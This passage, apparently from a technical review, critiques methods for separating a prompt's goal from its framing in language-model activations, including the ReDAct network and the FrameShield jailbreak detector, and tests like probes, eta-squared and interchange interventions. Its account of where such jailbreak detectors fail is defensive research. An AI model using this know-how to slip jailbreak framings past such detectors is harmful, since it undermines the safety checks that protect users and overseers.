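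Once the partner clearly stands out from the negatives, making it slightly more similar to the anchor hardly changes the contrastive loss, and a slightly better reconstruction easily outweighs a reduction of 0.00003. An anchor would need many more than e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 negatives to incur the full penalty. The partner's similarity affects the loss more early in training, when prompts with different goals still have similar outputs, and this may remain true for goals that are hard to tell apart.

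The loss also depends on which prompts serve as negatives. At ε² = 0.36, replacing one of the seven negatives with a prompt that shares the anchor's framing raises the loss from 0.012 to 0.068. Batches with several such prompts would therefore penalize a large framing component more strongly.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) choose negatives with a similar aim in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*. They train two encoders on robot videos, each with its own InfoNCE loss. The action encoder learns from pairs that show the same action under different visual conditions, such as camera angle and lighting, and the other encoder learns from pairs of different clips under the same conditions. Some of the action encoder's negatives have the same visual conditions as the partner, so the encoder cannot use those conditions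 to tell the two apart. Kim and colleagues warn that the two encoders can still encode overlapping information unless the loss has a further term.

### Can an adversary find it?

An adversarial classifier learns to predict the framing from v_A, the goal head's output. A gradient-reversal layer between the head and the classifier passes v_A on unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient going back to the head. Training therefore adjusts the classifier's weights to improve its predictions and the head's weights to make them worse. In the four-block example, a good classifier can read b from εb for any nonzero ε, so the head can only prevent this by removing the framing component completely.

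It is unclear how much ReDAct relies on gradient reversal. Farzam and colleagues say they add it in their main description, but in the implementation details they say only that they experimented with it. Neither Proposition 4.2 nor their bound on leakage accounts for it.

Researchers had used similar methods to separate style from content in text. *Disentangled Representation Learning for Non-Parallel Text Style Transfer* (2018) describes an autoencoder that encodes a sentence as a style vector and a content vector. One loss trains a classifier to predict the style from the style vector. Another trains the encoder to make an adversary's predictions of the style from the content vector as uncertain as possible.

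An adversary's failure during training is weak evidence that the information is gone. *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer* (2018) trained a text model against an adversary that predicted sentiment. As the adversary's weight in the loss increased, its predictions got worse, but a new classifier with the same architecture, trained on the finished representations, recovered the sentiment well. This may be because an adversary has to learn from representations that keep changing. For example, if training flipped the sign of εb, the adversary's predictions would fail until it adjusted, even though v_A would contain as much information about the framing as before.

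A strong adversary can also remove too much. When goal and framing are correlated, gradient reversal penalises even a v_A that contains only the goal. Giving the adversary the true goal as an extra input avoids this.

### Controlled leakage

The quantity in L_orth is what Farzam and colleagues call leakage. They do not aim to eliminate it, and they call it controlled if it stays within a chosen budget. Their Proposition C.2 gives an upper limit for its average over the data, Δ:

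Δ ≤ L/λ_orth

The loss L is a sum of terms that cannot be negative, so no single term can be larger than L. Since λ_orth · Δ is one of these terms, Δ is at most L/λ_orth, and the reconstruction error is likewise at most L/λ_recon. Both limits would hold even if the activations were random numbers.

With λ_orth = 0.5, a loss L of 0.2 guarantees that Δ is at most 0.4. But Δ cannot exceed 1 when the outputs have length 1, so the bound is informative only if the loss is below 0.5. L also has to exclude the adversarial term, because gradient reversal subtracts the classifier's loss and can make the total negative.

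The bigger limitation is that Δ is exactly zero in the four-block example, although each head reveals both factors.

Farzam and colleagues also argue that leakage has to stay above zero. If the two heads were perfectly orthogonal, they reason, combining any goal output with any framing output would give a valid prompt. But not every goal fits every framing, so training the decoder on coherent prompts should keep the heads from becoming orthogonal.

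This argument confuses statistical dependence with a nonzero inner product. Suppose we remove the translation in a story from the four contract prompts, and the other three are equally common. Goal and framing are now dependent, because every remaining translation prompt is a plain request. If v_A = (a, 0) and v_B = (0, b) as before, v_A carries about 0.25 bits of information about the framing, yet the inner product is zero for every prompt. The decoder can rebuild all three activations exactly, and its output for the missing combination does not affect the loss.

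Farzam and colleagues also tolerate some leakage because, they say, a heavy penalty could interfere with the other terms and suppress interactions that safety tools may need. Interference is a realistic concern when the network and the data are limited. But preserving interactions does not require leakage, because a nonlinear decoder can compute them from clean v_A and v_B.

A jailbreak detector that uses only v_B receives no information about the goal, or about any interaction between goal and framing, unless that information leaks into v_B. Such leakage could improve the detector's accuracy, but its success would then not show that framing alone is enough to detect a jailbreak.

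### Orthogonality and statistical independence

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Global Scalars*, also infer independence from a small angle-based score. Their detector of machine-written text has one branch for token probabilities and another for meaning. They penalised the squared cosine similarity between the branches' outputs. Unlike ReDAct's penalty, this one does not depend on the outputs' lengths. On held-out texts, the average squared similarity fell from 0.358 to 0.018, close to the 0.016 they measured for independent random vectors, and they concluded that the branches had become effectively independent.

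Independent random directions in d dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/d, which matches the score of 0.016 when d = 64. Two outputs that contain identical information can also have this score. If one randomly chosen rotation is applied to every v_A to get v_B, each output completely determines the other. Their expected squared cosine is still 1/d, because a random rotation turns any vector in a random direction.

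Covariance across prompts is a better test of dependence. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that splits its hidden state between one head for known concepts and another for everything else. Its independence loss pushes the covariances between the two heads' entries towards zero. Such a loss would detect the leakage in the four-block example, because the first block of v_A and the last block of v_B are both multiples of a.

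Covariance can still miss an interaction between goal and framing. Let a be the goal and b the framing, each 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. Suppose v_A = (a, εab), with ε nonzero, and v_B = b. Both entries of v_A have zero covariance with b, but their product is εb, since a² = 1, so the framing can be recovered exactly from v_A.

Kim and colleagues also push the joint distribution of their two outputs towards a normal distribution with zero covariances. If the outputs were jointly normal, zero covariance would make them independent. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that zero covariance does not guarantee independence for other distributions. Clean outputs for a short list of goals would be far from normal.

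In *IndiSeek learns information-guided disentangled representations*, Gui, Ma and Ma (2025) tested several methods in a simulation with six independent variables. The networks received a vector computed from the first two variables with sine and cubic functions, and had to learn a second vector containing the remaining information. Ideally, this second vector would depend only on the other four variables.

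In one method, which used an orthogonality loss, the second vector still depended noticeably on the first two variables. The same was true of another method, which instead minimised an upper bound on the mutual information between the two vectors, so replacing the orthogonality loss was not enough by itself. Gui and colleagues' own method combined the same kind of bound with a reconstruction loss, and its second vector depended only on the four variables it should.

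Earlier work on style and content also used mutual-information losses. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) describes one method that minimised an upper bound on the mutual information between style and content while maximising the information that the two embeddings kept about the sentence. *A Novel Estimator of Mutual Information for Learning to Disentangle Textual Representations* (2021) reports better trade-offs than adversarial training on two fair-classification tasks, in which a representation should be useful for a prediction without revealing a protected attribute. When the same approach was used to generate sentences, separating the factors made the style easier to change but also removed important information about the content.

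## How can one test whether two factors have been separated?

A network can reach the lowest possible training loss even when each of its two parts contains information about both factors. Separation therefore has to be tested after training, on new prompts. The common tests support different claims: that a part varies with a factor, that a classifier can predict the factor from that part, that the part's entries match the true factors, or that changing the part changes the language model's output as intended.

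### Does each part vary with its own factor?

Eta-squared is the share of the variance in a set of numbers that their categories account for:

η² = (sum of squares between category averages) / (total sum of squares)

For vectors, both sums run over all entries. The four contract activations without an interaction are (3, 3) for the plain summary, (1, 3) for the plain translation, and (2, 0) and (0, 0) for the corresponding stories. Their total sum of squares is 14. The goal averages account for 4 of this and the framing averages for 10, so eta-squared is 0.29 for the goal and 0.71 for the framing. A good goal part would be h₁ − h₂/3, where h₁ and h₂ are the activation's two entries. It equals 2 for both summaries and 0 for both translations, so its eta-squared is 1 for the goal and 0 for the framing.

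Farzam and colleagues test ReDAct this way. For the goal part in Llama-3-8B, they report values of 0.37 for the goal and 0.18 for the framing.

Such values mean little without the chance level. If the labels have nothing to do with the numbers, the expected eta-squared for k categories and n prompts is

(k − 1)/(n − 1)

With 500 framings in 5,000 prompts, the chance level of eta-squared for the framing is 499/4,999, or about 0.10. It is this high because each framing has only ten prompts, and the average of ten random numbers still has a tenth of the variance of a single number. If the same prompts had only 20 goals, the chance level for the goal would be 0.004. An eta-squared of 0.05 for the goal would therefore be far above chance, while 0.10 for the framing would be no evidence of leakage. For the four contract prompts alone, the chance level is 1/3.

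Epsilon-squared corrects eta-squared by subtracting the expected contribution of chance. It equals the adjusted R² of a one-way model, as *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests* explains. In the example with 500 framings, an eta-squared of 0.10 becomes 0 and one of 0.20 becomes 0.11. The corrected value can be negative, and *Negative estimate of variance-accounted-for effect size* (Okada, 2016) advises reporting it anyway. In Okada's simulations with a true effect of 0.010, four groups and 20 observations, more than half of the corrected estimates were negative. Replacing the negative estimates with zero raised the average to nearly six times the true effect.

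Neither correction accounts for goals and framings that tend to occur together. In the earlier data set, where 80% of summaries but 20% of translations were plain, even a perfect goal part has an eta-squared of 0.36 for the framing. If each framing occurs with only one goal, eta-squared is 1. Shuffling the framing labels among prompts with the same goal gives a fair baseline, because it preserves the association between the factors.

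Eta-squared can also miss leakage. Let a be 1 or −1 for the goal and b be 1 or −1 for the framing, with all four combinations equally common and no noise:

| Goal part | Eta-squared for framing | Linear probe for framing | Nonlinear probe for framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| (a, 0.1b) | 0.01 | 100% | 100% |
| (a, 0.1ab) | 0 | 50% | 100% |

Eta-squared measures how much of the variance a factor explains, and a small component can still reveal the factor completely.

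### What can a classifier read from each part?

Two-way probing means training four classifiers, or probes, one for each factor on each part. With a clean split of the balanced contract prompts, the goal probe scores 100% on the goal part and 50% on the framing part, and the framing probe does the reverse. If all four probes score 100%, the network has not separated the factors. A linear probe would miss the interaction in the last row of the table, so the test also needs a nonlinear probe.

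Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, ran a check of this kind on activations from two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They used a grammar to generate sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained probes to detect individual values of these concepts. Each probe detected its own value with high accuracy and performed at chance on the other concepts.

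Each probe's accuracy on the goal part should be compared with its accuracy on the raw activation. If a framing probe scores 98% on the raw activation and 97% on the goal part, the network has removed almost none of the framing information. A fall to 60% is stronger evidence of separation, but compression alone might cause it, so a framing probe should also be tested on a random projection of the raw activation with the same length as the goal part. The goal probe should do about as well on the goal part as on the raw activation.

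Training a probe on random labels shows how much it can memorise. Each story template gets an arbitrary label, which stays the same in the training and test sets. If the probe can predict these labels on new prompts from the same templates, it is recognising templates. A probe trained to predict framing could succeed in the same way, and testing it on templates absent from its training set would show whether it does.

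When the factors are correlated, the baseline for a framing probe is above 50% because the goal alone helps predict the framing. In the data with 80% and 20% shares, a probe is right 80% of the time even on a part that contains only the goal. Giving the probe the true goal label as well shows whether the part improves its predictions beyond what the label provides. A probe's failure to detect framing is weaker evidence than its success, because a larger probe or more data might still reveal it.

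### Scores for recovering the true factors

Research on identifiability mostly uses simulated data, where the true factors are available for comparison. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, reviewed 62 papers and found that 25 relied on the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), 9 on R² and 2 on disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI).

- MCC pairs outputs with true factors one to one, choosing the pairs with the highest total absolute correlation, and averages those correlations.
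- R² measures how well a regression on all the outputs predicts each factor, averaged over the factors.
- DCI disentanglement comes from a model that predicts every factor from the outputs. If p lists how an output's importance divides among d factors, the output scores 1 − H(p)/log d, where H is entropy. The final score is an average that gives more important outputs more weight.

For two factors, an output whose importance divides 90% to 10% scores 0.53 on DCI disentanglement, and an even division scores 0. With independent, balanced values of the goal g and framing f, the scores are:

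| Outputs | MCC | R² | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (g, f) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2f, −g) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (g − f, g + f) | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |

The scores differ because they tolerate different ambiguities. MCC allows outputs to change order and scale, and a rank-based version also allows each output to be a nonlinear monotonic function of its factor. R² allows any invertible linear mixture of the factors, so it cannot distinguish the first row from the last. DCI disentanglement requires each output to matter for only one factor, but several outputs may share a factor.

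The part of the representation assigned to the goal only has to be block-identifiable, which allows its entries to be mixed with one another, so a low MCC for individual entries may be harmless. R² is more suitable if a separate regression predicts each factor from each part, which amounts to two-way probing.

Joshi and colleagues tested whether the scores themselves can be misleading. They computed outputs from simulated factors with formulas instead of a trained network, so any misleading result came from the score.

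Correlation between the factors inflated MCC. A network that gives g + f as both of its outputs separates nothing, but its MCC is 0.71 if the factors are independent and √((1 + ρ)/2) if they have a correlation of ρ. For the earlier data, with ρ = 0.6, this is 0.89. In the simulations, MCC reached 0.97 for outputs that were still mixtures. DCI disentanglement understated the separation, falling close to zero for moderately mixed outputs that retained all the information. R² was unaffected.

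MCC also fails to detect missing factors. It was 1.0 even when the outputs contained only one of ten independent factors, because it scores only the matched pairs. As factors were dropped, R² fell roughly in proportion to the number that remained. The paper includes a proof that DCI disentanglement stays at 1, which conflicts with its description of a plot in which the score declines steadily. None of the scores showed whether a missing factor was redundant, meaning that two others jointly determined it.

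Using more outputs than factors made MCC understate separation and DCI disentanglement overstate it. When Joshi and colleagues spread each factor over several outputs without mixing factors, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two outputs per factor to 0.65 with ten, although the factors were fully recoverable. For linear mixtures, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 outputs per factor to 0.80 with ten, although every output still mixed the factors. R² fell sharply for one kind of nonlinear code.

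Even random outputs can have a high MCC. Noise with half as many outputs as samples had an MCC of 0.83, whereas its R² on held-out data stayed near zero. Joshi and colleagues conclude that MCC is unreliable when the number of outputs exceeds a tenth of the number of samples. By that rule, a 4,096-entry activation would need at least 40,960 prompts.

Their formula does not support this rule. It implies that with m outputs and n samples, the MCC of noise is roughly √(2 log(m)/n) or more, which does not depend on the ratio m/n alone. For 4,096 outputs and 500 prompts, the formula gives 0.18. They list the observed 0.83 next to a prediction of 0.48, which is what the formula gives for 10 outputs and 20 samples. Their advice to compute every score on random outputs of the same size, with the same number of samples, does not depend on the rule. This is especially important for goal and framing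 because they are discrete factors, which the study did not cover.

### Swapping one part between two prompts

An interchange intervention tests whether the language model uses a part of an activation, which probes and recovery scores do not show. It replaces that part with its value from another prompt, then runs the rest of the model on the altered activation.

The plain summary has activation (3, 3), and the story translation has (0, 0). If the goal part is h₁ − h₂/3 and the framing part is h₂, the plain summary has parts 2 and 3, and the story translation has parts 0 and 0. Replacing the plain summary's goal part with the story translation's gives parts 0 and 3. These convert back to (1, 3), which is exactly the activation for a plain translation. If the goal part were h₁ instead, the same swap would give (0, 3), which doesn't match any of the four prompts.

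The main test is how swapping one part changes the model's output. Successfully swapping only the goal part should make the model translate the contract without writing a scene. Swapping only the framing part should produce a scene with a summary. As a control, swapping the goal parts of two summary requests should not change the output.

A decoder that reconstructs activations imperfectly can change the output by itself. One can correct for this with

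h′ = h + ĥ(v_A′, v_B) − ĥ(v_A, v_B)

where ĥ is the decoder and v_A′ is the goal part from the other prompt. Only the difference due to the swap then enters the model. A swap at one token may also fail because later tokens can still read the original goal from other positions, so failure does not prove that the part lacks the goal.

Successful swaps also do not prove that each part contains only one factor. In the four-block example, a decoder might read the goal only from v_A and the framing only from v_B. Every swap would then work, even though a probe could read both factors from either part.

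### RAVEL

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turned interchange interventions into a benchmark. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with 563 to 3,552 examples and four to six attributes per type. A typical test takes a prompt asking which continent Paris is in and replaces one feature of the model's activation with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. If the feature represents only the continent, the model should now answer "Asia", but still answer "French" when asked which language people in Paris speak.

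- The cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the other entity's value.
- The isolation score is the share of swaps that leave another attribute unchanged, averaged over the other attributes.
- The disentanglement score is the average of the two.

Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B, generally on questions it answered correctly. They held out either a quarter of the entities or a quarter of the prompt templates for the final test, and reported each method's best layer:

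| Method | Score on new entities | Score on new templates |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Learned mask over entries | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Learned mask, also trained for isolation | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 56.5% | 57.3% |
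| DAS, also trained for isolation | 60.1% | 65.6% |

DAS learns a subspace by training directly on swaps that should change the target attribute. The last method adds a penalty for changing other attributes.

The scores are less impressive given that a method that does nothing would average about 50%, with a cause score near 0 and an isolation score near 100%. Principal components and the sparse autoencoder averaged less than that. The two scores are therefore more informative separately than as an average.

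Some attributes could not be separated by any of the five supervised methods. Changing a city's country also changed its language, and latitude and longitude changed together, but language and continent could be separated. This may be a property of the model rather than a failure of the methods. The attributes are also related in the world, since a city's country determines its continent. Goals and framings that do not combine naturally cause a similar difficulty, because it is unclear what output a successful swap should produce.

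Later studies extended RAVEL to other models and methods. On Gemma-2 2B, *MIB* (2025) found that replacing the whole activation failed to separate a city's attributes, while DAS found a meaningful signal in the middle layers. *SAEBench* (2025) adapted the test to sparse autoencoders by learning which autoencoder units to transfer from one city to another. On this version of the test, *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports an isolation score of 0.65 for its autoencoder. Some other autoencoders matched or exceeded this score, but only with more than 1,000 active units.

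The mix of questions can favour one score over the other. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) trained a subspace for a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B on five times as many pairs about the language as about all other attributes, which puts more weight on causing changes than on isolating them. In the test set of *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), half of the pairs are about the changed attribute, so a method that does nothing would get about half of the answers right.

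Tests of goal and framing are harder to score than RAVEL, whose answers are short and easy to check. A person or another model has to judge whether each output is a translation and whether it is a scene. The judge should not know which part was swapped.

### Do the parts work for new combinations?

A network might memorise its training prompts, so it must be tested on prompts held out of training. All rewrites of one starting prompt should go on the same side of the split. If the pairs were split at random instead, nearly every test prompt would also appear in training, because prompts in GoalFrameBench typically belong to dozens of pairs.

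The easiest test uses new wordings of goal and framing combinations seen in training. A harder test holds out whole combinations. With ten goals and ten framings, one could train on 80 combinations and test on the other 20, while keeping every goal and every framing in the training set. A network that stored each combination separately could pass the first test but would have no basis for passing the second. RAVEL's splits hold out entities or templates, which tests a different kind of generalisation.

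Four prompts are too few for this test. If the activations for three of them are used to predict those for the fourth and the prediction is wrong, the error could come from an interaction between the two factors, which can't be detected from three prompts alone.

Held-out combinations can still share superficial cues, such as the greater length of the story prompts in the contract example. Two more prompts break the link between length and framing:

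- "Summarise this contract, covering the rent, the deposit, the notice period and who pays for repairs." (16 words, plain)
- "A lawyer summarises this contract. Write the scene." (8 words, story)

A framing part that encodes only length would classify both incorrectly. Vocabulary also needs to be controlled, because "scene" and "lawyer" occur only in the original story prompts. Adding a plain request to translate a contract between a lawyer and a client removes part of that cue. A classifier that uses only word counts is a useful baseline. If it predicts the framing perfectly, the test set cannot show that the framing part encodes anything more than word counts do.

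### Why detectors and steering vectors are weak evidence

When a steering vector works, we know that its direction affects the output, but it may affect more than one factor. For example, the confounded goal vector calculated earlier also makes stories plainer, but it could still pass a test that only counts summaries.

Mueller and colleagues measured such side effects for three kinds of sparse autoencoder. DCI disentanglement was high, which suggested that most units represented only one concept. They then increased the unit most correlated with each concept and used probes on the final layer to measure the change in every concept. Selectivity was the effect on the target divided by the summed effects on the values of other concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across the reported settings, so the side effects together were larger than the intended effect. But the sum covers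 seven to nine other values, so each side effect could still be small.

They also steered two concepts at once. The sum of the effects of steering each concept alone predicted the joint effect almost perfectly, with R² between 0.98 and 1.00. Two vectors can therefore have additive effects even when each vector changes both concepts.

Better jailbreak detection is even weaker evidence that two factors have been separated. Farzam and colleagues present their detector's accuracy as support for ReDAct's separation, but the detector would also work if the supposed framing part encoded only whether the goal was harmful. Its accuracy could also come from differences in prompt length, or from differences between prompts written by people and by GPT-4.1.

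A fairer test would pair harmful and harmless goals with the same framings, and run the same detector on the framing part, the goal part, the raw activation and the output of an untrained network. If the detector is as accurate on the goal part or the raw activation as on the framing part, its accuracy is not evidence that the network isolated the framing.

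## What have experiments found about goal and framing?

Farzam and colleagues trained ReDAct on eight language models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. For each model they measured eta-squared, the share of a part's variance that the goal labels or the framing labels explain:

| Model | Goal part: goal | Goal part: framing | Framing part: framing | Framing part: goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
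| Llama-3-8B | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The goal part clearly favours the goal over framing in most models. The framing part favours framing only narrowly, with 0.22 for framing against 0.18 for the goal in Llama-3-8B, and 0.22 against 0.20 in Qwen2-0.5B.

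Farzam and colleagues published two conflicting sets of values for Mistral-7B. The table above uses the values from their appendix, where Mistral's framing part is slightly more associated with the goal than with framing. Yet according to the accompanying text, each part consistently favours its own factor. In the main text, the goal part has values of 0.37 for goal and 0.12 for framing, and the framing part has 0.23 for framing and 0.19 for goal. The differences between the two sets are too large to be due to rounding, and the February 2026 preprint does not explain them. The abstract that ICLR lists as *Disentangling goal and framing for detecting LLM jailbreaks* contains no figures that could show which set is correct.

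Comparing the two values within one part can also mislead, because goal labels and framing labels have different chance levels. GoalFrameBench contains 983 bare goals. If these are all distinct and each of the 6,269 prompts counts once, random numbers would give an eta-squared of about 0.16 for the goal. The 0.18 to 0.20 in most of the framing parts is barely above that, so less goal information may have leaked into them than the table suggests. But Farzam and colleagues do not report the number of framings, so it is unclear how much of the 0.22 for framing is also due to chance.

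Comparing the two parts on the same labels is safer. In Llama-3-8B, framing explains 22% of the framing part and 18% of the goal part, and in Qwen3-4B it explains 29% and 18%. Framing explains more of the framing part than of the goal part in all eight models. The goal explains more of the goal part in every model except Mistral, where the two parts tie. ReDAct therefore sorts the two factors to some extent, the goal better than the framing.

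It is harder to tell how much of this sorting is due to ReDAct. Farzam and colleagues state that leakage is lower than in a randomly initialised network, but they give no values for that network or for the undivided activations. If framing already explained 20% of the variance in Llama-3-8B's raw activations, training would have changed little.

### Do goal and framing follow separate pathways?

Farzam and colleagues trained a separate ReDAct network on each layer and plotted eta-squared across the second half of the layers. In Llama-2-7B, the goal's association with the goal part peaks at a different depth from framing's association with the framing part. They take this to suggest language models process the two factors through "distinct pathways", but in their appendix they more cautiously describe the patterns as hypotheses for future research.

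A peak in eta-squared does not show where a model computes a factor. If the goal accounts for 4 units of variance at layer 20 and everything else accounts for 6, eta-squared is 0.4. If later layers add 6 units of other variance, eta-squared falls to 0.25, even though the goal still accounts for 4 units.

The profiles also depend on how well each network trained. Choosing the best layer did not improve jailbreak detection for Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B, and Farzam and colleagues suspect that ReDAct had trouble converging on some layers of these models. Poor convergence could also explain a low value at one layer.

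In every model Farzam and colleagues tested, training converged quickly on layers near the output and much more slowly on layers near the input. They suggest that goal and framing become easier to separate as the prompt passes through the network, and that early layers mostly contain surface features of the text. The difference could also be due to scale, because activation vectors usually get longer with depth and the reconstruction loss depends on their squared length. Unless the activations are rescaled first, the loss curves of different layers aren't directly comparable.

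Both findings concern decodability, or how easily an outside network can extract a factor from activations. Evidence for separate pathways would require an intervention, such as one that disrupts the goal at some layer without changing the model's response to framing.

### FrameShield

FrameShield, the jailbreak detector that Farzam and colleagues built on the framing part, measures how far a prompt deviates from harmless framings.

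First, it takes the framing parts of about 1,200 harmless prompts and computes their mean μ and covariance matrix. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the directions in which harmless framings vary, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them. For a new prompt with framing part v_B, FrameShield computes

z = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ(v_B − μ)

where the columns of U are the eigenvectors and Λ contains the eigenvalues. This step, called whitening, expresses each deviation in standard deviations. FrameShield then drops the leading directions that together explain 80% of the variance, and adds up the squares of the remaining entries of z. The sum is the prompt's anomaly score.

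FrameShield scores a prompt's deviation only along directions where harmless framings differ little from one another. Suppose harmless framings have variances of 8, 1.5 and 0.5 along three directions. The first direction explains 80% of the total variance, so FrameShield leaves it out of the score. A prompt that deviates by 3 and 1 along the other two directions scores 3²/1.5 + 1²/0.5 = 8, while a prompt that deviates by 9 along the first direction alone scores 0.

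If the framing parts of harmless prompts are roughly normally distributed, their scores follow a chi-squared distribution. FrameShield sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of that distribution, so about 5% of harmless prompts should exceed it by chance. For two remaining directions the threshold is 5.99, so FrameShield would flag the first prompt and pass the second.

One version of FrameShield uses the last layer. Another uses 125 prompts labelled harmful and 125 labelled harmless to select a layer from the second half of the network. It chooses the layer where the two groups' average scores differ most relative to the spread of scores.

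Farzam and colleagues mainly compare FrameShield with JBShield, which searches undivided activations for directions associated with toxic content and with jailbreaks. These are the accuracies on GoalFrameBench:

| Model | JBShield | FrameShield, last layer | FrameShield, selected layer | Selected layer, unseen goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
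| Vicuna-7B | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

With a selected layer, FrameShield is more accurate than JBShield on all eight models, though only by one point on Llama-3-8B. On Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, however, JBShield has the higher F1 score (0.75 to 0.69 on both), which accounts for both missed harmful prompts and false alarms.

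Accuracy and F1 together reveal more than either does alone. If e is the share of prompts that a detector gets wrong, the share that it correctly flags as harmful is

F1 · e / (2(1 − F1))

On Llama-2-7B, the last-layer version has an accuracy of 0.58 and an F1 of 0.70. This means that of every 100 test prompts, it correctly flagged about 49 and correctly passed only about 9. If half of the test prompts were harmless, it wrongly flagged roughly four-fifths of the harmless ones, instead of the intended 5%.

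The same formula gives reason to doubt a second comparison, which uses a published collection of jailbreak prompts. On Llama-3-8B, Farzam and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.96 for FrameShield, 0.77 for JBShield and 0.60 for LlamaGuard, a model trained to classify unsafe text. FrameShield's F1 of 0.86 implies that at most about 16% of its test prompts were harmful, while LlamaGuard's F1 of 0.75 implies that at least about 60% were. Either the detectors were tested on different mixtures of prompts or the F1 scores use different definitions. JBShield's scores have the same problem, so the three accuracies can't be compared as reported.

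Farzam and colleagues argue that FrameShield should generalise to new goals because it relies only on framing. To test this, they built the reference set from some categories of goal, such as fraud or misinformation, and tested the detector on others. The selected-layer version lost accuracy on five of the eight models and gained on three. Its average accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.74, and its accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.94 to 0.65. The last-layer version's average hardly changed, from 0.73 to 0.72.

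If the framing part contained only framing, and framings were similar across the categories, new goals should not cause large drops. The drops suggest that the framing part still contains information about the goal, or that different kinds of goal came with different framings.

Farzam and colleagues do not report running FrameShield on undivided activations or on the goal part. They compare it with JBShield, which uses undivided activations but is a different method, so the comparison cannot show whether separating goal from framing improved detection. Testing whether the language model itself uses framing requires changing its activations and observing the effect on its output.

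### Moral framing in Gemma 3 4B

*Shingeki no Features* reports an experiment on Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google, using 40 moral dilemmas from the manga *Attack on Titan*, each told in sympathetic, condemning and abstract versions. After controls for writing style, probes detected the framing with up to 80% accuracy. But adding the average framing direction to the activations reproduced less than 5% of the difference that framing made to the model's moral judgments.

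A later version of the study, *Decoded but Unused* (2026), adds dilemmas from *Game of Thrones*, bringing the total to 100. It compares the pretrained Gemma model, which has only learned to predict text, with the instruction-tuned model, which was trained further to follow requests. The study measures judgment by asking the model whether the actions are justified and subtracting its logit for "No" from its logit for "Yes". Logits are the scores a model computes before converting them into probabilities.

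| | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe accuracy for framing | 92% | 97% |
| Average shift from condemning to sympathetic | 0.04 | 12.18 |
| Highest cosine between framing and judgment directions | 0.05 | 0.31 |

The framing is almost equally easy to decode from both models, but only the instruction-tuned one changes its answers. *Decoded but Unused* concludes that instruction tuning connects an existing representation of framing to the judgment. The pretrained model's 95% confidence interval is narrow, from −0.09 to 0.16, but this could be because its "Yes" and "No" scores barely respond to the content of any dilemma. If so, the question is a poor test of what the pretrained model uses.

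For the instruction-tuned model, there is direct evidence of use. The experimenters ran the model on both versions of a dilemma and copied the final token's activation at layer 20 from one run into the other. They measured the effect as

R = (patched − recipient) / (donor − recipient)

where each term is a yes-minus-no score. An R of 1 means that the copied activation moved the judgment all the way to that of the other version. The average was 0.89 when a condemning text supplied the activation and 0.52 when a sympathetic one did. These figures cover the 83 dilemmas where the versions differed by at least 2 logits. Among the 65 that differed by at least 4, the averages were 0.79 and 0.23, so the effect of copying from sympathetic texts is much less certain. *Decoded but Unused* attributes the asymmetry to the model's tendency to condemn by default.

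Copying a whole activation transfers much more than one average direction, so this result is compatible with the earlier failure of steering. Another test in the later study changed more than one direction but less than the whole activation. The experimenters found the four main directions in which paired texts differed, removed any component along the judgment direction, and deleted what remained from the activations at layer 20. This reduced the shift in judgment by 82%, compared with 20% for deleting the judgment direction alone and at most 23% for deleting four random directions. The model's use of framing therefore seems to depend on several directions, which would explain why adding a single one had so little effect.

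The effect is also fairly localised. Replacing the outputs of ten attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention step) with their averages cut the shift from 12.18 to 5.04. Doing the same to ten randomly chosen heads did not reduce it.

"Framing" is broad in these dilemmas and can change the facts as well as the perspective. In one dilemma, the narrator of the sympathetic version is a man who unleashes a mass attack and explains the threat to his people, while the narrator of the condemning version is a refugee boy in the path of the attack. In a control set of ten dilemmas, the versions matched in register, length and emotional vocabulary, and the shift was still 10.78. This rules out some differences in style as the cause, but not differences in the information each narrator provides. The question stays the same, so the experiment does not test whether an edit to the framing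 would preserve the goal.

### Swapping activations between two forms of a question

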